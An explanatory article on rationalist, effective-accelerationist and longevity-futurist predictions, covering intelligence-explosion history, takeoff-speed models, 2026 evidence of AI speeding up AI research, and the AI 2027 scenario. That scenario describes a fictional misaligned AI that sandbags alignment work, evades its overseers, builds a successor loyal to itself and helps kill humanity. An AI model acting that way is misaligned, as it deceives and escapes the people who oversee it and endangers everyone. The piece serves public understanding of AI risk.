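# Rationalists, effective accelerationists and their predictions of rapid AI takeoff and radical life extension

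## Who are the rationalists and the effective accelerationists, and what do they predict?

The rationalists and the effective accelerationists (e/acc) are two movements that formed on the internet and care a great deal about the future of artificial intelligence. The rationalists gathered around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong in the late 2000s. They study how to reason under uncertainty, and many of them believe that advanced AI could kill everyone. Effective accelerationism began on Twitter in 2022, partly as a reaction against that belief. Its followers want people to build AI and other technology as fast as possible, with little central control.

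Two predictions that outsiders often attribute to both rationalists and effective accelerationists (e/acc) don't fit either group very well. The first is that AI will soon improve itself and race past human ability within months, and the second is that people alive today may escape death from old age. Rationalists disagree about how fast AI will advance, and many fear that it will end lives early. The founders of e/acc published no date for advanced AI and professed no special loyalty to the human body. The best-known dates for the end of ageing come from a third group, the longevity futurists, who include the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. The confusion is understandable because the three groups share intellectual ancestors, and some of their future members wrote to the same mailing list in the 1990s.

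### Shared origins

The idea that machines might overtake people quickly is about as old as the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it to Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers and eventually take control. The British mathematician I. J. Good then proposed a mechanism. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

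Good argued that a machine far surpassing every person at all intellectual activities could design a better machine, since designing machines is one of those activities. Its successor could do the same, creating a feedback loop that Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. An accelerationist today could adopt Good's opening sentence as a motto, and a rationalist could adopt the proviso about docility. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century, so this tradition's missed predictions date back almost to its start.

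The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He gave the idea its lasting name, calling the event the Singularity because he thought existing models of the future would stop working at that point. He claimed that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but he also named several routes besides AI, including networks that "wake up", close links between brains and computers, and biological enhancement of the human mind.

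Vinge expected the change to come quickly once it began, and he wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or even a day or two, afterwards. He thought it could lead to the physical extinction of humanity at worst and make immortality achievable at best. He also acknowledged that hardware might stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work, in which case no machine would ever "wake up".

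By then such ideas had an organised audience, the Extropians. They were a circle of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, the philosopher Max More launched their journal in 1988 and co-founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, and the institute's email list began in 1991. A reporter for The Observer (1995) found programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians crammed into an apartment in Culver City, California.

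*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) includes an unlimited lifespan in the first of the movement's five principles. More endorsed research on ageing and, as a stopgap, "biostasis", which means preserving the body in the hope of later revival. Cryonics, the low-temperature version, is the form that people buy. In the longer run he hoped for "uploading", the transfer of a personality from the body into a better vehicle. He listed AI as one of many technologies and attributed belief in a coming Singularity only to "some of us". The Extropians therefore shared the goal of defeating death, but did not all expect a sudden leap in AI.

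In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued about the Singularity on the Extropians' list, with Vinge taking part. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that human progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran no faster, and that a century of ever faster computers had barely changed the rate of growth. He thought that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its current pace, total output might double every two years, which he doubted was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. The programmer Hal Finney replied that computers might not yet have reached the scale at which they matter. Vinge sorted the possibilities into no Singularity, a "hard takeoff" and a "soft takeoff". He ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome and failure to master complex software as the second most likely.

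Hanson also mentioned that he had been arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another member of the list. Yudkowsky expected AI to advance through a few big wins, while Hanson expected many small insights.

### From the Singularity Institute to LessWrong

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky posted "The Plan to Singularity" to the Extropians and other lists, as the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records. That July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins. MIRI would become the most insistent voice against building superintelligence, but by its own account its first goal was to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than people. Within about three years, Yudkowsky concluded that nobody knew how to make such an AI pursue human values, which researchers now call the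 alignment problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that. *Tech Strikes Back*, an essay in The New Atlantis, dates the change to 2005. MIRI (2013) explained that it changed its name because it had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University and wanted to avoid confusion between the two brands.

Yudkowsky started a transhumanist mailing list, SL4, in 2000. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* describes his annoyance at members who he thought could not reason properly. He concluded that AI safety needed people with better habits of thought and set out to train them. From November 2006, he and Hanson were the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human rationality. In early 2009, Yudkowsky used his posts there to start a new community site, LessWrong, and recruited some of its first users from SL4.

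Around 2013 many core members moved on to other projects or their own blogs. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander was an early regular, according to the EA Forum. His blog Slate Star Codex, and its successor Astral Codex Ten, became the main way into the community for many readers. By then rationalists were a loose network of sites, friendships and organisations with no membership roll or agreed doctrine, so their predictions need to be attributed by name rather than to rationalists as a group.

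The network overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Some effective altruists work on poverty or animal welfare and have little interest in AI. Others, called longtermists, share the rationalists' concerns because they give great weight to the distant future and so to anything that might end it. Grants show how close the ties became. Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with effective altruism, had given MIRI over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The EA Forum also reports that LessWrong and the organisation that runs it had received about $760,000 from Open Philanthropy and $2 million from the Future Fund by that summer.

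MIRI now holds that human extinction is the default result of building superintelligence, and it wants all AI development to stop until someone solves alignment. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's position is the starkest in the community, and many rationalists think the danger is real but smaller.

The Extropian interest in defeating death survived in this branch, though few people acted on it. In the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey*, 47 of 2,565 respondents, just under 2%, had signed up for cryonics or were finishing the paperwork. That is roughly 50,000 times the worldwide rate. Both Yudkowsky and Hanson have publicly advocated cryonics, but 14% of those who answered a question about their frustrations with the site named this part of its philosophy as a major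 one. Respondents chose whether to take the survey, so the figures describe keen readers better than the whole network. Signing up for cryonics is also a bet on later revival, and people who expected medicine to cure ageing before they died would have less reason to sign up.

### The accelerationist branch

In May 2022 a Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism in a post that he later admitted was partly a joke. The New Atlantis describes the name as a jab at effective altruism, and lists AI safety and effective altruism as the movement's chief adversaries. Prominent technologists took an interest, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. In late 2023 the magazine *Forbes* revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, founder of the computing company Extropic AI.

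On 10 July 2022, Jezos and bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They based their case on an interpretation of thermodynamics and on trust in free markets, and wrote of hastening a "technocapital singularity". They did not say what year it would happen or estimate how long AI would take to go from human level to far beyond it. Verdon puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at "zero or near zero", as quoted in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, a critic's attack on both movements.

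The founders sounded almost indifferent to death. They declared "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life" and said this set them apart from transhumanists. The critic in Truthdig objects that most transhumanists have no such allegiance either, and More's hopes for uploading support his objection. But More wanted a particular person to survive the move out of the body, while Jezos and bayeslord wrote about the growth of intelligence in general. Nothing in their notes implies that people will live longer.

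Individual followers may hope for more. Giulio Prisco, an Extropian since the 1990s, wrote in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) that the new movement was about everything the old mailing lists used to discuss, including biotechnology and mind uploading. His enthusiasm is good evidence that the two movements attract some of the same people, but weaker evidence of what e/acc predicts, because he was reading his own long-standing interests into it and had not yet decided whether to adopt the label.

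### What the forecasts measure

Much of the quarrel over AI forecasts comes from people using one word for two quantities, so a few definitions help.

**AGI and superintelligence.** Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. A system that could replace a typical accountant, programmer or translator would be a candidate. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, including mathematics and military strategy. Forecasters define AGI differently, so a predicted date for it means little without the definition. Vinge described a mind of human quality that merely ran a million times faster as "weakly" superhuman. He doubted that speed alone would produce a deeper kind of superhuman intelligence, since a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight.

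**Timeline and takeoff.** A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts up to about a year, and a slow one lasts several years or more. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and superintelligence in 2045 has a short timeline and a slow takeoff. Vinge's essay combined a long timeline with a fast takeoff, since he allowed for up to 37 years of waiting and then perhaps days of upheaval. Whether a fast takeoff is plausible depends on how strong Good's feedback loop would be, and the arrival date of AGI does not settle that.

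An AI's **time horizon** measures what it can do now. It is the length of task the AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take an expert two hours, though the model may finish in five minutes. Its 80% horizon will be shorter, perhaps twenty minutes, because reliable success is harder, so a time horizon has to be given with its success rate.

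**Median and most likely year.** A forecaster's median is the year by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Her most likely year, or mode, is the single year with the highest probability. Suppose she gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2028 and a 4% chance in each of the next twenty years. Her most likely year is 2028, but her median is 2036, because the probabilities add up to only 48% by the end of 2035. A newspaper could report either year as her prediction. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2028, her forecast has not been refuted, because she gave that outcome an 80% chance. In a survey, the median is the middle respondent's answer. If five people answer 2027, 2029, 2035, 2060 and 2100, the median is 2035, which does not show that their answers span more than seventy years.

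**Life expectancy and maximum lifespan.** Period life expectancy is the average age newborns would reach if today's death rates applied throughout their lives. Maximum lifespan is the greatest age anyone reaches. If one of ten babies dies at birth and the other nine live to 90, life expectancy is 81. If doctors save the tenth baby and she also lives to 90, life expectancy rises by nine years, but maximum lifespan is still 90. A rise in life expectancy therefore does not show that ageing has slowed.

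Longevity futurists make the bolder claim that medicine will reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which it adds at least one year to remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. A woman who could expect to live fifteen more years at 70 could then still expect at least fifteen more at 71, at 72 and at each later birthday.

### Three groups, three sets of predictions

The groups overlap in membership but differ in their predictions, and even people with similar backgrounds disagree. Hanson debated on the Extropians' list, wrote Overcoming Bias alongside Yudkowsky and advocates cryonics, but he has long doubted the sudden takeoff that Yudkowsky warns about. According to an encyclopedia-style entry on doc.surf, Kurzweil was also a member of the Extropians' list, along with Hanson, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Kurzweil forecasts human-level AI in 2029 and a Singularity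 in 2045, with an optimism that MIRI gave up two decades ago.

| Group | Takeoff | Danger from AI | Death and ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalists | Divided. Yudkowsky expects a fast takeoff, Hanson a slower one. | Many think extinction a serious risk, and MIRI calls it the default outcome. | Many would like to defeat death and a small minority have signed up for cryonics. There is no agreed date. |
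| Effective accelerationists | They want to speed AI up. The founding notes give neither a date nor a duration. | Verdon puts the risk of catastrophe at or near zero. | The founders care about the spread of intelligence, in bodies or in machines, and forecast no cure for ageing. |
| Longevity futurists such as Kurzweil | Kurzweil expects exponential progress and a gradual merger of people with machines. | They acknowledge risks and generally expect the benefits to win. | They expect medicine to reach longevity escape velocity in time for many people now alive. |

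## Why might AI progress accelerate suddenly?

People who expect a sudden acceleration rely on Good's feedback loop, in which each AI helps to build a better one. Participants in this debate disagree about how strong the loop is, though few deny that it exists. Rationalists themselves are divided on the question, and the best-known early debate about it was between Yudkowsky and Hanson on Overcoming Bias in late 2008.

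### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky observed that people have improved their tools and knowledge for thousands of years, while the human brain has stayed much the same. A human researcher who makes a discovery about AI improves a machine but not her own mind. An AI that made the same discovery would be improving its own ability to make discoveries. Yudkowsky called this recursive self-improvement and thought it would behave quite differently from ordinary technological growth.

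The argument depends on small improvements in a mind producing large gains in capability. Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was the difference between people and chimpanzees. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's but follows the same general plan, and the two lineages separated only a few million years ago, yet only humans have built rockets. Unlike a person, an AI could also copy itself, run on faster chips and rewrite its own code.

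Yudkowsky compared the loop to a nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction dies away if each split causes slightly less than one further split on average, and grows exponentially if each causes slightly more than one. A few extra bricks of uranium can make the difference. He thought self-improving AI would be similarly sensitive to small changes. For progress to continue at a human pace, diminishing returns would have to cancel the feedback almost exactly, and he saw no reason to expect that. He expected the loop either to fizzle out or to run away, in which case a single project might go from roughly human ability to overwhelming superiority in weeks or even hours. The community nicknamed this event "foom".

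Hanson, an economist, replied that most innovation consists of many small improvements by people in different organisations, who copy, sell and leak one another's ideas. Engineers already use computers to design better computers, yet no chip company has left the rest of the world behind as a result. A firm with better tools gains a modest lead, and then its rivals buy the tools or make their own. Hanson expected AI to need a large stock of knowledge, which one team was unlikely to produce alone.

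In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), Hanson estimated that human output doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. Another jump of similar size would cut the world economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. He differed from Yudkowsky mainly in expecting the whole economy to speed up together. This matters for safety because in Hanson's scenario many parties own powerful AI and can check one another, while in Yudkowsky's one machine's goals may determine the future.

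Yudkowsky returned to the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he asked how much extra thinking a mind gets back when it invests effort in improving minds. He looked for clues in computer chess, the history of computer chips and, again, human evolution. Natural selection did not get any better at finding improvements as our ancestors' brains grew. If each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, he argued, the growth in ability should have slowed, but it apparently didn't.

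Yudkowsky himself discussed a weakness in that inference. Better brains may have become more useful as language and culture developed, so selection for them may have grown stronger late in human evolution. He admitted that the evidence left many questions unanswered, and asked people on every side to write down curves relating investment to returns that could be proved wrong by historical evidence.

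### Christiano's continuous takeoff

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and regular contributor to LessWrong, expected AI to transform the world quickly but without a sudden jump. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubled over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within one year. The word "slow" is misleading to outsiders, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown.

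Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy in a year, someone will probably be able to build one that is slightly worse. That system would still be worth an enormous amount of money, so as long as many companies are trying, one of them should build it and sell it. The world would then already be changing fast when the stronger system arrived.

He also responded to the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to do science. When selection began to favour something closer to that, scientific ability improved quickly from a low base. AI companies, by contrast, try to make every generation of their systems useful, so they are less likely to miss a large, easy improvement.

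Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this question in 2021, and MIRI published the transcripts. Yudkowsky thought that a few people could still find an insight that gave AI abilities earlier systems lacked. He also doubted that economic output would give much warning, because regulation and slow adoption could keep AI out of most industries until very late. Christiano replied that where people invest heavily, progress on the things they care about has usually been fairly smooth. They struggled to find bets that would soon show who was right, because they made similar predictions for the next few years and disagreed about the final stage of AI development.

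All three men belong to the rationalist community or are very close to it, so its members have had well-developed arguments against a sudden takeoff for as long as they have had arguments for one.

### How strong does the loop have to be?

Later researchers took up Yudkowsky's request for explicit curves. Tom Davidson published an influential model of takeoff in 2023 while at Open Philanthropy, and he and others continued the work at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. Researchers at Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI trends, estimated some of the same quantities. The AI 2027 scenario uses a related calculation.

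These models are easiest to follow if the number of chips is held fixed, so that all progress comes from software. Software efficiency doubles when the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves, which gives a company roughly twice as much AI labour from the chips it has. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles.

Now suppose AI does all the research and its effort grows in proportion to efficiency. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one. But the workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

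| *r* | Work needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | 12.3 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 1.74 times | 0.87 times | 2.9 years |

When *r* is 0.8, the AI researchers keep multiplying, but the problems get harder even faster, so progress slows down. When *r* is 1.25, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before, so even infinitely many doublings would take only about 7.7 times as long as the first. If the first takes six months, they would all happen within about 46 months. The first ten would make software about a thousand times more efficient, and all the rest would happen in the last year.

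Software cannot double in efficiency forever, so the infinite sum only describes progress until it nears some limit. The formula also assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they hinder one another or duplicate work, both the acceleration and the slowdown become gentler, although the dividing line between them stays at *r* = 1.

Published estimates fall both above and below that threshold. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found a value somewhat below 1 for the chess engine Stockfish and higher values for some other kinds of software. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They thought a software intelligence explosion would probably compress more than three years of progress into one, and put the chance of it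 compressing more than ten years into one at about 20%.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists and AI researchers, gives a newer estimate. They measured *r* by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Assuming that both triple each year, they got a value of about 1. The method is sensible when progress is steady, but the inputs are uncertain. They also list estimates of efficiency growth at the frontier that range from 2.5 times a year, for the initial stage of training alone, to 10 times a year for the whole process. If effort still triples each year, the low estimate would make *r* about 0.8, which implies a fizzle, and the high estimate would make it about 2.1, which implies a rapid explosion.

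The simple model also assumes that AI has taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues dropped that assumption and expressed the strength of the loop as *r* multiplied by two other numbers: the extra research effort a company gets from a more capable AI, and the extra capability it gets from more efficient algorithms. If the product exceeds 1, progress keeps speeding up even with no additional people or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. When AI does all the research and research effort grows in step with efficiency, the other two numbers multiply to 1 and only *r* matters. While people still do part of the work, the product is less than *r*, so the loop is weaker.

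Full automation does not guarantee Good's "intelligence explosion", because the problems may get harder too quickly. It may not be necessary either, since a loop that still involves people can sustain itself if the other links are strong enough.

### What could slow it down?

The most serious objection is that a shortage of computing power for experiments could limit the acceleration. AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which uses a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If a company suddenly had a million automated researchers but no new chips, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

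One reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. They can also test ideas on small models, and more efficient software reduces the computing power each test needs. How much this helps depends on how easily thinking can replace computing power, which nobody knows. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who both co-wrote the September paper, tried to measure this in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but their results were inconclusive.

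Another problem with small experiments is that many past discoveries helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power for training. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further adds nothing because there isn't enough computing power to exploit the better algorithms. They respond that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because computing power kept growing. If it stopped growing, automated researchers could look for methods that suit small training runs, as academic laboratories already do.

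A large training run can also last for months, and the designers of the next model may need the finished one before they can start. This would rule out a takeoff that lasts only hours, at least with present methods, but it is a weaker objection to one that lasts a year. Companies can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. If efficiency doubles, a model that took three months to train takes six weeks. Companies can also improve a finished model with further training or better tools instead of training a new one from scratch.

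AI might run short of data instead. The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in finding and preparing better data. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without problems to practise on, and that these come only from slow and expensive contact with the real world. If so, an AI confined to a data centre could become a superb AI researcher but remain a poor diplomat or farmer.

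That argument seems stronger against a sudden rise in every ability than in research ability alone, because AI research supplies many of its own problems and a computer can check the answers to a lot of them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" capabilities, which improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy, and consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. But they warn that a narrow acceleration could lead to a broad one. A narrow system might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would ease the shortage of data in other areas.

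Even the narrow loop may stall if AI can improve only some parts of the process. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same. If AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half, because the other step costs as much as before. At Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, engineers already produce code so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder. A company can automate review as well, but the speed-up then depends on how well AI does the hardest remaining part.

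Automated researchers also seem to run out of ideas sooner than people do. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The test covered one optimisation task and one generation of agents, so it is better evidence of the loop's recent strength than of a permanent limit.

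A takeoff that needs more chips has to wait for factories, power stations and the money to build them. One reply is that better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips, which help to train better AI. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. In the economists' model, this economic loop and the software loop may together sustain an acceleration that neither could alone. The economic loop is slower, though, and investment can't outgrow the economy for long.

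People may also decide to slow AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" as one of five principles for legislation. His proposal suggests that he doesn't expect technical bottlenecks to prevent it.

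In a note on their paper for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill wrote that they did not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Is the loop already running?

The answer depends partly on what people mean by recursive self-improvement. Some use the phrase whenever AI helps to build AI, and in that sense it began years ago. Others reserve it for growth that keeps accelerating. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* notes that it often means full automation with no human intervention, and that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. A company using the first sense can therefore announce that recursive self-improvement has started without claiming anything Hanson would have denied.

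Companies have published evidence that AI now does a large share of their research. Anthropic scored its internal work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

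OpenAI's figures also show rapid improvement but uneven performance. *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their best coding agents for three months.

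The amount of work AI does is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. A researcher might hand a quarter of her tasks to AI and find that the rest take as long as the whole job used to. Lines of code are an even worse guide, because AI makes it easy to write more of them. Surveys can also be unreliable. Staff at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic risk report, says it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also criticises the company for neglecting the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it.

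Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Claude was writing a large majority of the company's code at the time, so a large share of AI-written code does not necessarily mean a similarly large increase in research speed.

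The strongest evidence so far came in November, when METR published an 11-week assessment of Anthropic that drew on interviews, confidential research and unreleased models. Its researchers found that the models' progress on benchmarks had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. They attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. They were confident that it did not come from scaling up training computation faster than before, and they found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck over the next year.

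This is roughly consistent with what Anthropic said in August. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it raised the pace of progress to about 1.6 times what it would otherwise have been, which is short of double. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a wide METR interval for the total speed-up, roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

Readers outside Anthropic can't check the most important part of the case. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted what METR considered its most useful evidence, because Anthropic said it might help competitors. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR itself grew out of a research centre that Christiano founded. None of this makes the estimate wrong,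 and the evidence for the benchmark gains doesn't come only from Anthropic. But the evidence that AI caused the speed-up is weaker than the evidence that it happened.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a prominent rationalist blogger, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, although he acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear. The extrapolation requires speed to keep rising, not just to double, and the economists' model shows why these are different.

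Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September that the loop would sustain itself if research productivity rose by about 15% with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. To estimate the actual increase, they took the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff had reported and spread it over the 16 points by which Claude had improved since February 2025. Even with this generous figure for the gain, the increase was about 9% per point. They concluded that the loop was probably not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

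On those numbers the loop has a strength of about 0.6, below the threshold of 1 at which it would run away by itself. Each step of progress leads to another 0.6 of a step, which leads to another 0.36, and the total approaches 2.5 steps. So as long as people and chips keep increasing at their usual rate, algorithmic progress could become about 2.5 times as fast as it would be without the feedback, and then stay at that pace. METR's 1.9 might come from a loop that will never run away by itself, or from an early stage of one that will.

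*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model to reach the same conclusion, that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology likewise warns in *When AI Builds AI* that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

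The 9% threshold also depends on an *r* of 1, which assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If they become ten times as efficient, the highest estimate on the economists' list, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop has already passed it. But research effort may have grown much faster than the economists assumed. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If companies are getting the same progress from far more effort, *r* is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher.

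Sceptics have reason to ask for clearer signs of an intelligence explosion. The futurist and novelist Naam (2026) did so in the title of *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published that September, several weeks before METR's assessment. A near-doubling of progress at one company partly answers him. It supports the claim that AI now speeds up AI research, but it doesn't show the runaway growth that Yudkowsky described. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without people.

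The next few generations of models should be more informative than the last few. If each additional point of capability gives researchers a larger percentage boost than the one before, the feedback loop is approaching the threshold. If the boost shrinks, the factors slowing progress are outweighing the feedback. Outsiders can't yet track this boost closely, because it depends on how much companies spend on running AI for research, on experiments and on staff. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on spending to run AI for research.

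## What did AI 2027 forecast, and how was the forecast made?

In April 2025 AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published *AI 2027*, a story that assigns dates to Good's feedback loop. In it, a fictional American company automates its own research and creates superintelligence by December 2027. In one of the two endings, AI then kills nearly everyone.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of AI 2027. Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI and was already known for a scenario he published in 2021. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Larsen had done safety research at MIRI, and Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite the text, and AI Futures Project's *About Us* credits him with "the fun parts". Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong,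 built the website. The scenario therefore came from the centre of the rationalist community, although Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about imminent AGI, was among those who commented on drafts.

The team wrote the story one period at a time without aiming for a particular ending, then scrapped it and repeated the process. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises in which participants played the roles of companies and governments.

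### The story

The company, OpenBrain, is a few months ahead of its rivals and concentrates on AI that can help with AI research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster, so a week of research achieves what would take a week and a half without AI. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027. A month later Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

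In March 2027 OpenBrain develops Agent-3, a superhuman coder. The company runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up thirtyfold. By June most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful. Agent-4 arrives in September and is better at AI research than any person. With 300,000 copies at work, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

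Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and only a small part encouraged honesty. OpenBrain's safety team becomes suspicious when adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks, suggesting that it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company leaders and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, knowing that a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

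In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 and not to people. Robots and AI systems take over the economy, and in 2030 they use biological weapons to kill nearly all of humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, and people stay in control (AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, 2026).

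The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They added the other to show a more hopeful outcome, and found it harder to write because the story had to recover from a bad situation. AI 2027 recommends neither ending. The authors were much more confident in the story up to the end of 2026, which mostly extends existing trends, than in what follows. In the story, AI takes about a year to go from being a competent research engineer to being better than everyone at everything, but they thought this could plausibly happen five times faster or slower.

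### When would a superhuman coder arrive?

The story depends on separate forecasts of when a company will have a superhuman coder and how long it will take to get from there to superintelligence.

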